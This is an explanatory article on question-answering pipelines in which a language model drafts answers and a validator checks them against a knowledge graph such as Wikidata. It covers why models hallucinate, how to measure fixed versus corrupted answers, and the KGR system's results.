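# Reasoner and validator pipelines for LLM question answering: does checking answers against a knowledge graph help?

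## What a reasoner and a validator do

A reasoner and validator pipeline is a question-answering system with two parts. The reasoner produces a first answer using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The validator checks that answer against a knowledge graph, which stores facts as named relations between people, places and things. Depending on the result of this check, the system returns, changes or withholds the answer.

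Developers build such systems because language models make factual errors that readers rarely notice. But a check can miss errors or turn right answers into wrong ones.

### Why language models state false facts fluently

Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that older language models often produced plain nonsense, which made their errors easy to spot. Modern models write false sentences as smoothly as true ones. Alansari and Luqman separate contradictions of known fact, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, from fabrications that no record can confirm, such as a Sarah Collins who travelled to Mars in 2022. The difference matters for a validator because a graph will probably list Riyadh as the Saudi capital but will have no entry saying that Sarah Collins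 did not go to Mars.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Suppose someone uses the model as a sorter, counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and tests it on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the sorter's mistakes put a floor under the model's own error rate when it writes:

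error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the gap between the model and its training data in how much probability lies above the threshold. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one true date and 364 false ones, and ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, so the floor depends mainly on the misclassification rate. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the sorter does little better than chance on dates missing from the training text, and the floor rises towards 100%. A related result is that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone.

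Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. They propose penalising wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their judgements learn to sound sure.

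*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. Kalai and colleagues respond that a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates, though it answers very little. A reasoner with a validator aims to keep most of the model's range while gaining some of the database's reliability.

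### Knowledge graphs, triples and queries

*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) adopts a broad definition of a knowledge graph, in which nodes stand for entities and edges stand for relations between them. An edge and the two nodes it connects form a triple of subject, relation and object, such as *Santiago, capital of, Chile*. A general statement such as "all capitals are cities" needs a more expressive form. It belongs in an ontology, which formally describes the kinds of things in the graph and the relations allowed between them. Software can combine the triple with the general statement to derive that Santiago is a city.

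Graphs are easy to extend because they tolerate gaps. If the organisers of a festival have not announced a date, the editors leave that edge out. But a missing triple may mean that something is false, that nobody knows it, or that nobody has entered it yet. A validator that treats every missing triple as false is making the closed-world assumption, and on an incomplete graph it will reject many true answers.

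Wikidata, a free graph that volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts, held more than 123 million entries in October 2026. Each has a number, because names are unreliable: Wikidata's *SPARQL tutorial* notes that "Johann Sebastian Bach" is also the name of a German painter. The composer is Q1339, and the relation "father" is P22. SPARQL is the language for putting questions to such a graph, and a SPARQL query is a triple, or several, with blanks in it. This one retrieves the composer's children:

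```
SELECT ?child
WHERE { ?child wdt:P22 wd:Q1339. }
```

The query service returns every entry that can fill the blank `?child` to form a triple that exists in the graph, including Carl Philipp Emanuel Bach. A question with two steps needs two triples. To find Bach's grandchildren, one triple finds his children and another finds their children.

A query can run without errors and still return the answer to the wrong question. For example, swapping the two ends of the triple above turns it into a query for Bach's father. Confusing "instance of" with "subclass of" can cause a subtler error. *Gone with the Wind* is an instance of "film", and "film" is a subclass of "work of art", so a query for direct instances of "work of art" misses it. In October 2016 that query returned only 2,815 works, with no error message.

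### One question through the pipeline

In an invented example, a reasoner is asked, "In which city was the author of *Dracula* born?" It drafts a short chain of steps: Mary Shelley wrote *Dracula*, Mary Shelley was born in London, so the answer is London. But Bram Stoker wrote the novel, and he was born in Dublin. The second step is true and the logic is sound, yet the mistake in the first step makes the answer wrong.

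A typical validator first splits the draft into separate claims, here one about authorship and one about a birthplace. It then matches the names to entries in the graph, which can go wrong because *Dracula* is the name of a novel, a character and many films. Next it retrieves the triples around those entries and keeps only the relevant ones, because a well-known entity can have too many to read at once. Finally, it compares the claims with these triples. The birthplace claim passes, but the authorship claim conflicts with the triple *Dracula, author, Bram Stoker*, so the validator raises a flag, which marks the answer as apparently wrong.

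What happens now depends on the system's design:

- Accept. With no flag, the draft goes out as it stands. Some systems also let a draft through if the flag is weak.
- Rewrite. The system corrects the draft using the retrieved triples. A careless rewrite replaces Shelley with Stoker and leaves London in place. A good one goes back to the graph for Stoker's birthplace, which nobody had reason to look up before.
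- Retry. The reasoner receives the question again, perhaps with the reason for the flag, and drafts afresh.
- Abstain. The system returns no answer.

A fixed rule for choosing among these outcomes is a gate.

The same pipeline can also discard a correct answer. Suppose the draft had credited *Dracula* to Sheridan Le Fanu, another Irish writer of vampire fiction who was born in Dublin. The validator would flag the false authorship claim, and a system that abstains on every flag would withhold the final answer even though it is correct. Checking the steps of an answer is a different task from checking the answer itself, and a pipeline can do well at one and badly at the other.

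### Facts before the answer, checks after it

A developer with a knowledge graph can look up the facts and give them to the model before it answers, instead of checking the answer afterward. *Large Language Models Meet Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes graphs that supply background knowledge from graphs that serve as "refiners and validators". *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likens retrieval before the answer to an open book, and separates it from methods that evaluate or correct text the model has already produced.

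For the *Dracula* question, looking up the facts before the reasoner drafts an answer seems better than checking the draft afterwards. The question names the novel, so one lookup returns its author, and with that information the reasoner might never have answered Shelley.

The best reason to draft an answer before querying the graph is that the draft can name entities that the question does not. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, give the example "When is Frédéric Chopin's father's birthday?" ChatGPT answered 17 June 1771, while Wikidata gives 15 April. A lookup on the question's only named entity, Frédéric, fetches facts about the composer. The birthday is in the entry for his father, Nicolas, whose name appears in the draft but not in the question. Guan and colleagues built their system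 around this observation. It extracts claims from a draft and rewrites the draft to fit the graph.

Such questions are common in tests of multi-step reasoning. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) call the unnamed link a "bridge entity". In a question about when Radiohead's singer was born, the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. The researchers sorted 100 questions from their collection by hand, and 42 required the reader to identify a bridge entity before taking the second step.

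The advantage depends on the draft naming the right bridge. If the draft names Mary Shelley, the lookup returns accurate facts about the wrong person. The advantage is also only over a single lookup on the question, which is the simplest way to fetch facts in advance. Ma and colleagues describe systems in which the model explores the graph step by step before answering, and these can reach Nicolas Chopin without a draft. So if a pipeline with a validator beats a model alone, the gain may come entirely from access to the graph rather than from the checking.

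### What the validator inspects, and what does the checking

Besides checking claims, the validator can check the query in systems where the reasoner writes SPARQL and the graph returns the answer. The answer then depends on how well the query translates the question, and *Q-NL Verifier* (2025) frames the task as making sure the two have the same meaning. The validator can also check the facts that support the answer, before or after the reasoner uses them, and discard any that are irrelevant.

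| What the validator inspects | A fault it could find in the *Dracula* case | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The claims in the answer | The draft names Shelley as the author | A false claim on which the graph has no triple |
| The query that produced the answer | The query asks for the birthplace of the novel | A sound query that returns a wrong entry from the graph |
| The facts the answer rests on | The retrieved triples concern a *Dracula* film | Good facts that the reasoner misreads |

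The query fault in the table is one that an ontology can expose, since novels have no place of birth.

Validators come in three kinds, and some systems combine them. One kind is a second language model, which is appealing because its blind spots may differ from the reasoner's. Wang and colleagues report a case outside live question answering in which researchers trained a small "judge model" to estimate how well a larger model would do on questions drawn from a graph, at a fraction of the cost of querying the larger model.

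The validator may be the same model as the reasoner, called again with new instructions. Guan and colleagues use one model for every step from extracting claims to rewriting the draft, which avoids extra training. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models can tell reasonably well when they are right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which gives some reason to expect this to work. But a model that attributes *Dracula* to Shelley once may do so again, so the check probably depends mostly on the knowledge graph triple the model is given the second time.

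The validator may instead be a set of rules. Ma and colleagues mention a system that filters and re-ranks candidate answers by their type in Wikidata, so that a question asking for a city should not be answered with a person. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they miss errors they do not cover. A type rule would accept London even when the correct answer is another city.

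### The question sets

Four public collections of questions supply many of the scores in this field.

- WebQSP: Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, paired 4,737 questions from web users with SPARQL queries over Freebase, a graph that Google later shut down.
- ComplexWebQuestions: Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, extended WebQSP's queries by program and had crowd workers rephrase the results, which gave 34,689 harder questions such as "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?"
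- Mintaka: Sen, Aji and Saffari (2022), in *Mintaka*, collected 20,000 questions that crowd workers wrote freely, linked them to Wikidata entries and had them translated into eight languages.
- HotpotQA: Yang and colleagues gathered about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia passages, without tying them to any graph.

How a dataset was built affects what a validator can achieve on it. The reference answers in WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions come from Freebase, so a validator that consults Freebase is using the source of the answer key, including its errors. A validator that consults Wikidata has no such guarantee on Mintaka. Sen and colleagues found a path of at most two relations between the question's entity and the answer's for 97% of the questions they could link, but they treat this as an upper limit on what Wikidata can answer, since a path may use the wrong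 relations. HotpotQA was deliberately not restricted to a knowledge base, so the graph may not contain the fact in question, and the validator must then decide how to treat an answer it can't check.

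## How to measure whether a validator helps

When a flag leads to a rewrite or a retry, the change in accuracy is the share of all answers that went from wrong to right (fixed) minus the share that went from right to wrong (corrupted). Every other question scores the same with or without the validator.

### The net effect of acting on flags

Five numbers determine those two shares:

- A, the reasoner's accuracy before any check
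- c, the catch rate, or the share of wrong answers that the validator flags
- a, the false-alarm rate, or the share of correct answers that it flags
- r, the share of flagged wrong answers that the system fixes
- k, the share of flagged correct answers that the system corrupts

Wrong answers make up 1 − A of the total. The validator flags a share c of them, and the system fixes a share r of the flagged ones, which gives (1 − A)·c·r. The same steps for correct answers give A·a·k. Therefore:

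change in accuracy = (1 − A)·c·r − A·a·k

This is bookkeeping, so it holds exactly on any set of questions for which someone has measured all five numbers. Take an invented validator with c = 0.5, a = 0.1, r = 0.4 and k = 0.2. (Measured catch and false-alarm rates can be much less favourable.) Here is what it does to 1,000 answers from a weaker and a stronger reasoner:

| | A = 0.80 | A = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
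| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 100 | 25 |
| Answers fixed | 40 | 10 |
| Correct answers | 800 | 950 |
| Correct answers flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Answers corrupted | 16 | 19 |
| Change in accuracy | +2.4 points | −0.9 points |

The validator is equally good in both columns, but the stronger reasoner leaves it fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to make wrong. Gains and losses cancel when the reasoner's accuracy is A = c·r / (c·r + a·k), which is about 0.91 here. Above that point, this validator lowers overall accuracy.

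Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same identity for any extra call to a model and shows that the requirement rises steeply with the model's initial accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the share of wrong answers fixed must be more than three times the share of correct answers corrupted for the call to raise accuracy. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as large. So a pipeline that corrupts more than one in 19 of a 95% reasoner's correct answers loses accuracy even if it fixes every error.

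In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions and then reconsidered every answer, which amounts to setting c and a to 1. It started with 2,921 correct answers and 349 wrong ones. It fixed 122 of the wrong answers (35%) and corrupted 159 of the correct ones (5.4%). Accuracy fell by 1.1 points despite the higher fix rate because most of the initial answers were correct.

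The invented example may even be too favorable to validators of strong reasoners, since it keeps r at 0.4 in both columns. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper and resist correction. If so, r falls as A rises, and the break-even point comes sooner.

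### How reliable a flag must be

Hegde (2026) shows in *Detection Is Not Enough* that acting on flags raises accuracy only if the share of flagged answers that are wrong exceeds k / (r + k). For the invented validator, this threshold is one third. At A = 0.80, 100 of the 180 flagged answers are wrong (56%), which is above the threshold. At A = 0.95, only 25 of 120 are wrong (21%), which is below it.

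Hegde's own experiment shows how high the threshold can be. The reasoner was LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model by current standards, which solved 27.8% of 1,319 school arithmetic problems. Instead of a knowledge graph, the validator was a trained classifier that looked for false equations and other signs of trouble in the written working. It flagged 540 answers, of which 473 (87.6%) were wrong. Retrying the flagged answers fixed only 58 of the 473 wrong ones and corrupted 50 of the 67 correct ones, for a net gain of eight questions. At those rates, retries help only if more than 85.9% of flagged answers are wrong. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained about 66 questions, or five percentage points.

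Repair was the bottleneck in that experiment. A knowledge graph might do better, because a triple can supply the right fact as well as show that the first answer was wrong. To find out, someone has to measure r, which can't be calculated from a pipeline's overall score. To recover all five numbers, a developer has to record for every question whether the first answer was right, whether the validator flagged it, and whether the final answer was right.

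### When the validator only filters

Some systems withhold a flagged answer instead of trying again. The number of correct answers then can't rise, but the answers that get through are more reliable. Their accuracy is:

accuracy among passed answers = A(1 − a) / [A(1 − a) + (1 − A)(1 − c)]

The numerator counts the correct answers that pass, and the denominator counts all answers that pass. At A = 0.80, with the same c and a as before, 720 correct and 100 wrong answers pass out of 1,000. Accuracy among the answers that pass is about 88%, and coverage is 82%.

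The filter's rise from 80% to 88% can't be compared directly with the 2.4-point gain from retrying, because the two figures measure different benefits. Retrying gives users 24 more correct answers, while the filter gives them 80 fewer correct answers and 100 fewer wrong ones. Whether the filter helps overall depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a correct answer earns one point and a withheld answer earns nothing, the filter raises the total score when a wrong answer loses more than 0.8 points. For the reasoner at 95%, the same filter withholds 95 correct answers to stop 25 wrong ones, so a wrong answer would have to lose more than 3.8 points. Wrong answers could easily be that harmful in a system that answers questions about drug doses, but not in a pub quiz app.

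Accuracy among passed answers is also easy to improve. It rises whenever c is larger than a, which only requires the flags to be better than chance. It rises to 97% even for the 95% reasoner, which loses accuracy from retries. A developer who reports this figure without coverage has therefore given very little evidence that the validator helps.

A validator that filters answers can also increase the number of correct ones if the reasoner uses more computation to try again after each rejection. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, study systems in which the reasoner keeps trying until the validator accepts an answer. They argue that with unlimited attempts, the system's accuracy approaches the accuracy among accepted answers. They call the difference between this accuracy and the reasoner's own "verifier gain", which would be about eight points in the example.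 Across 144 pairings of reasoner and validator, verifier gain predicted the real improvement better with ten attempts allowed than with three. (Their "false positive" is a wrong answer that the validator accepts, not a false alarm.) Retrying helps only if the reasoner sometimes gets the question right, so a reasoner that credits *Dracula* to Mary Shelley on every attempt would not benefit.

### Counting changes on the same questions

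A paired evaluation compares the reasoner's answers to the same questions with and without the validator, counting how many change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Ideally, both versions start from the same saved first answers, because a language model may answer differently when asked twice, and those differences would otherwise be mistaken for effects of the validator.

Total scores can hide how many answers a review fixed and how many it corrupted. Reitich uses a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on 200 arithmetic problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. The review may have corrupted eight answers and fixed none, or corrupted 17 and fixed all nine wrong ones. These cases would call for different remedies, but we can't tell from the totals which one occurred.

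Pairing also saves questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

N ≈ 7.85 × (variance of the paired differences) / (difference in accuracy)²

Each question contributes +1 if the pipeline fixes the answer, −1 if it corrupts it and 0 otherwise. A validator leaves most answers alone, so most of these values are zero and the variance is small. For the invented validator at A = 0.80, the formula gives about 755 questions for a paired test, compared with roughly 4,200 per version if the two versions are tested on separate sets. At A = 0.95 the harm is smaller, so a paired test needs about 2,800 questions. Many tests of strong reasoners that use a few hundred questions therefore have little chance of showing whether a validator of this quality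 helps or hurts.

All of these counts depend on the reference answers, some of which are wrong.

### McNemar's test

Suppose a validator fixes five answers and corrupts one in a test of 50 questions. Accuracy rises by eight points, a gain that would look impressive in a results table but comes from only six changed answers.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, looks only at those six. If the validator made no difference on balance, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as lopsided as the real one. With n changed answers, of which m go in the rarer direction:

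p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n, and the factor of 2 counts lopsided splits in either direction. Here p = 2 × (1 + 6) / 64, or about 0.22. Six fair coin tosses split five to one or more unevenly about that often, so the eight-point gain is weak evidence. With five changes or fewer, p can't fall below the customary 0.05 threshold even if every change is a fix. Hegde's retries produced many more changes, but 58 were fixes and 50 were corruptions, a nearly even split that gives p = 0.50.

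The formula above gives the exact test. A common approximation is faster to calculate, but it can make a borderline result look significant when the exact test does not. Kotawala cites two language models whose scores differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximation gives a p-value of 0.049, and the exact test gives 0.054. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact test when fewer than 25 answers change.

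### What a paired bootstrap adds

McNemar's test uses only the questions whose outcome changes. If the validator fixes five answers and corrupts one, p = 0.22 whether the test set has 50 questions or 5,000, although accuracy rises by 8 percentage points with 50 questions and by only 0.08 with 5,000. A paired bootstrap estimates the size of the gain and its uncertainty.

*Lost in the Request* (2026), which tests software agents that handle email, describes the procedure. For a test of 50 questions, a computer draws 50 at random, with repeats allowed. It keeps each question's outcomes with and without the validator together and recalculates the gain. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true gain. The procedure also works for partial credit, which McNemar's test cannot handle.

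Resampling also suits tests that ask each question several times. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) ran every question three times per model and resampled whole questions, so that three attempts at one question did not count as independent evidence.

The bootstrap overstates significance when few answers change. If a validator fixes five answers out of 50 and corrupts none, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.0625. The bootstrap gives about 0.01, because only about one resample in 200 leaves out all five fixed questions. *evalci* sensibly reports a bootstrap interval alongside the significance test. The interval shows how large the gain might be, and the exact test guards against reading too much into a few changes.

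### Controls that isolate the validator

A pipeline can significantly outperform the reasoner alone for reasons other than the checking. It also gives the reasoner a second attempt, more computation and access to a graph. Any of these could raise accuracy even if the validator's flags were useless, so each needs its own control.

| Other possible source of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| A second attempt at the question | A plain request to re-check |
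| Retrying some answers, no matter which | Random flags at the same rate |
| More computation | Majority voting, or another method at equal cost |
| Access to the graph | The same graph facts, shown before the reasoner answers |

Asking a model to review its own answers often helps, even without outside knowledge. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that, pooled across models, self-correction significantly improved results on every benchmark tested. On SAT puzzles, whose solutions are easy to verify, it removed about 66% of the errors on average. Zhang's results show that, without a control that revises every answer, a selector can get credit for gains that come from revision alone. Llama-3.1-8B solved 17.4% of a set of arithmetic problems at first, and 43.6% when a trained selector chose which answers to revise. Revising every answer gave 43.0%, so the selector added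 only 0.6 percentage points. The comparison can also favour the selector. On the yes-or-no reading questions, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%.

Developers can send the plain request after every answer, to test whether the validator's flags are useful, or only after flagged answers, to test whether its explanation is useful. Orzechowski and colleagues did the latter. After a flag, they told one copy of the reasoner which specific rule its query had broken. Another copy, resuming from the same point in the conversation, received only "Please re-check your answer."

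Comparing the validator's flags with random ones shows whether it picks the right answers to retry. The invented validator flags 18% of answers at A = 0.80. If the same share is flagged at random, c and a are both 0.18, and if r and k stay the same, accuracy falls by 1.4 points instead of rising by 2.4. The validator's choices therefore make a difference of 3.8 points, which is more than the 2.4-point gain. Hegde ran this comparison on 400 development questions, where retrying the flagged answers gained 4.8 points and retrying an equal number of random ones lost 2.7. Hegde did not repeat it on the final test questions, where the gain from flags was much smaller.

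Equal computation matters because there are simpler ways to use it, such as majority voting (also known as self-consistency), in which the model answers a question several times and the system returns the most common answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, treats the comparison with such alternatives as a separate research question from whether correction works at all. A fair comparison should count the validator's calls as well as the reasoner's. If the validator is a larger model than the reasoner, an obvious alternative is to have the larger model answer the question alone.

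The control most specific to this field is to show the reasoner the graph facts before it answers. If it then does as well as the full pipeline, the improvement came from the facts rather than the checking. Orzechowski and colleagues tested each ontology as background in the prompt, as a check on the answer, and as both. When the lookup depends on the draft answer, as in the question about Chopin's father, a fair control would give the retrieved triples to the reasoner without a verdict and let it answer again.

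### A study that publishes its paired counts

*Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of change, measured against a majority vote over the same saved answers. The system uses no external knowledge graph. The reasoner answers each question three times, and the system turns each chain of reasoning into a small graph of claims and the links between them. It then compares the three graphs to find conflicting claims. A larger model judges the disputed claims without seeing the final answers. If it rejects a claim that supports the majority answer, and the evidence favours a different answer, the reasoner tries once more. Otherwise the majority answer stands.

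The study covers 4,868 questions on medicine, arithmetic and logic. The accuracies below are averages over five benchmarks, each with equal weight.

| Reasoner | Fixed | Corrupted | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63 | 29 | 72.09% | 72.74% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 38 | 7 | 66.17% | 66.58% |

For Qwen, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.0005, and the bootstrap interval for the gain runs from 0.14 to 1.15 points. Llama's counts are more lopsided, with p below 0.00001. The gains over the vote are therefore probably real, at least for this one set of saved answers, but they are small. Compared with a reasoner that answers without writing out its steps, the same system gains 8.65 points with Qwen and 15.83 with Llama. More than nine tenths of that advantage disappears when the system is compared with the vote instead.

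It is also unclear how much the graphs contribute. The model that judges the claims has 30 billion parameters, compared with seven or eight billion for the reasoners, so some of the gain may come from its greater knowledge. On a subset of 160 questions, the vote answered 116 correctly, the full system 118, and a version without the graph links 117. Differences of one or two answers are too small to show how much the graphs contribute.

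The published counts allow a test of the net-effect formula. The system fixed 4.8% of the 1,306 questions that Qwen's vote got wrong and corrupted 0.8% of the 3,562 that the vote got right. At those rates, the break-even accuracy is about 86%. The vote scored 91.9% on the arithmetic problems, so the formula predicts a net loss of about five answers there, but the system gained five.

The formula is exact for the questions used to measure the rates, but the rates differ between kinds of question, so predictions for other questions can be wrong. Reitich found the same problem with arithmetic questions of five levels of complexity. When the test contained only one level, predictions missed the final accuracy by 7.1 points on average using overall rates and by 3.8 using rates for that level. A developer who wants to know whether a validator will help therefore has to measure it on the kind of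 questions the system will receive.

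## Checking claims and candidate answers against graph facts

Guan and colleagues published Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting (KGR) in November 2023. They believed it was the first system to use a knowledge graph to revise a model's finished answer. Its reasoners (the March 2023 ChatGPT, text-davinci-003 and Vicuna 13B) are long superseded, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. But several later systems repeat its steps, and some researchers still use it as a baseline.

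### How KGR corrects a draft

KGR starts from a question and a draft answer that includes the reasoner's steps. The same language model then does five tasks, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

1. Extract claims. The model breaks the draft into single factual statements.
2. Detect entities. It picks out the names in each claim that are worth looking up, and the system fetches the Wikidata triples around them.
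3. Select facts. The system splits these triples into batches, and the model picks the relevant ones from each batch.
4. Verify claims. The model compares each claim with the selected triples and writes a suggested revision.
5. Rewrite. The model revises the draft to follow the suggestions.

The new draft can then go through the same steps again.

KGR fetches many triples and then chooses among them, although a precise query would return far fewer. Guan and colleagues decided against using queries because a model that writes them needs a lot of annotated training data, which differs from graph to graph, and may still produce queries that don't run. The verification step writes a suggestion for each claim because the triples alone might not lead the model to change its draft.

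An example of a full run, with ChatGPT as the reasoner, uses the HotpotQA question "The city where Alex Shevelev died is the capital of what region?" The draft answer was the Central Federal District, based on the claims that Shevelev died in Moscow and that Moscow is the capital of that district.

In the first round, KGR selected the triples *Alex Shevelev, place of death, Rome* and *Central Federal District, capital, Moscow*. The claim about Shevelev's place of death failed the check, and the claim about Moscow passed. KGR then replaced Moscow with Rome and changed nothing else. The final answer was still wrong, and the correction had introduced a false claim that Rome is the capital of a Russian federal district.

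By the second round, the draft mentioned Rome, so the lookup returned *Rome, capital of, Lazio*. The claim about the Central Federal District failed the check, and the answer changed to Lazio, which is correct. A single round could not easily have found this answer, because neither the question nor the first draft named Rome.

Repeating the check could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Guan and colleagues ran several rounds on HotpotQA questions with text-davinci-003 and found that KGR made most of its corrections in the first round, after which its performance stayed roughly level. CRITIC, an earlier system that checks drafts against web searches, tended to get worse with more rounds. Its searches could return different evidence each time, whereas the knowledge graph gave KGR the same facts.

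### What KGR gained, and over which baseline

The tests used about 50 questions each from Mintaka, HotpotQA and Simple Question. Simple Question is a set of 100,000 one-step questions built from Freebase. The table shows exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. "Chain of thought" means the model writes out its steps before answering. "Facts first" means the system runs KGR's entity detection and fact selection on the question and gives the resulting triples to the reasoner before it answers.

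| Questions and reasoner | Reasoner alone | Chain of thought | Facts first | KGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Question, ChatGPT | 22.0 | 10.0 | 54.0 | 58.0 |
| Simple Question, text-davinci-003 | 34.7 | 38.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Mintaka, ChatGPT | 42.9 | 53.1 | 48.0 | 53.1 |
| Mintaka, text-davinci-003 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| HotpotQA, ChatGPT | 18.4 | 24.5 | 28.0 | 32.7 |
| HotpotQA, text-davinci-003 | 22.4 | 29.2 | 22.0 | 34.0 |

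The largest gain is ChatGPT's rise from 22.0 to 58.0 on Simple Question, or from 11 to 29 correct answers out of 50. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the worst case, where KGR made all 11 originally correct answers wrong and corrected 29 others, McNemar's test gives p = 0.006.

But very little of this gain comes from checking. Showing ChatGPT the facts before it answered raised its score to 54.0. The remaining four points amount to two questions, and a net difference of two can't be statistically significant, no matter how many answers changed in each direction. With text-davinci-003, showing the facts first beat KGR by one question. This is to be expected with one-step questions, which already name the entity to look up.

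A draft should help on multi-step questions, and KGR beat facts first by between 4.7 and 12 points on Mintaka and HotpotQA. However, facts first is a weak baseline there. It scored below plain chain of thought in three of the four comparisons, possibly because its prompt did not ask for written steps. The Shevelev draft opens with "Let's think step by step", the usual chain-of-thought instruction, so the chain-of-thought score is probably the best estimate of how accurate KGR's drafts were before any check. Compared with chain of thought, KGR gained nothing with ChatGPT on Mintaka, where both scored 53.1, and between 4.8 and 8.2 points in the other three cases. Each question is worth two points, so these gains are roughly two to four answers.

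Even those small differences are uncertain, because the methods do not seem to have answered exactly the same questions. On a 50-question test, every percentage score is an even number, but many of these scores are not. The chain-of-thought score of 46.3 on Mintaka matches 19 correct answers out of 41, and no other total up to 50 gives that score. With the nine missing questions included, the score would be between 38, if all nine were wrong, and 56, if all were right, so KGR's 52.0 might be anywhere from 14 points ahead of chain of thought to four points behind.

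KGR also calls the model at least five times per round, and Guan and colleagues did not compare it with a majority vote that used a similar amount of compute.

Later runs with newer models give mixed results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DTKG*, re-ran KGR as a baseline for their own system. With Llama 3 8B as the reasoner, KGR's exact match was below plain chain of thought on five of six question sets, including a drop from 66.6 to 62.3 on Mintaka. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was above chain of thought on both sets they tried, by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 3.3 on MuSiQue, another multi-step question set. The models are small and the researchers had an interest in showing that their own system was better, so neither result is strong evidence.

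### Finding the right entities and facts

Guan and colleagues examined KGR's errors on 50 questions from Mintaka and 50 from Simple Question. Most of the errors came from entity detection and fact selection. The validation step, which compares claims with triples, was among the more reliable parts.

In a separate test of entity detection on Mintaka, the language model had a precision of 0.45, so fewer than half of the entities it picked were relevant. Its recall was 0.60, so it missed four in ten of the relevant entities. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.48, the best of the methods tested, ahead of two standard tools, spaCy at 0.39 and Wikifier at 0.33. Using all three together raised recall to 0.74 but lowered precision to 0.30.

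When the model misses an entity, the pipeline doesn't retrieve the triples around it, and a false claim may pass because nothing contradicts it. When the model picks a useless entity, fact selection has to search through irrelevant triples. KGR sometimes looked up common words such as "films" or "apple", and then had to find one useful triple among large numbers of irrelevant ones. Retrieving more triples slowly raised the share of useful facts that KGR found, but sharply lowered the share of its selected facts that were useful.

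Claim extraction caused fewer failures, but an error there could affect every later step. Some extracted claims kept pronouns from the draft, and a claim such as "he was born in Dublin" gives the next step no name to look up.

Newer models have eased part of this problem. Wang and colleagues varied how many candidate triples DTKG keeps for its final ranking. With Llama 3 8B, semantic accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 85.8% with 50 candidates to 77.8% with 60 and 73.8% with 70, which they attribute to the model's limit on input length. Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts much longer inputs, showed no similar drop. Its exact match was 56.8% with 50 candidates, 58.2% with 70 and 58.1% with 90.

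The basic approach has changed less. *DARE* (2026) describes a claim checker that still fetches every triple involving an entity in the claim and has a language model choose the most relevant. It then repeats the lookup for the new entities it finds, so it can follow a chain of facts. Like KGR, it avoids writing a formal query, in this case because a query must use the graph's own name for each relation, and models often choose the wrong name.

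Another remedy is to train a model to convert text into graphs. *ClaimPKG* (2025) reports that general language models struggled to express claims as small graphs, even when the prompt contained examples. A one-billion-parameter model trained for this task did better than a general model with 70 billion parameters. A developer may therefore get better claim extraction from a small specialised model than from an expensive general one.

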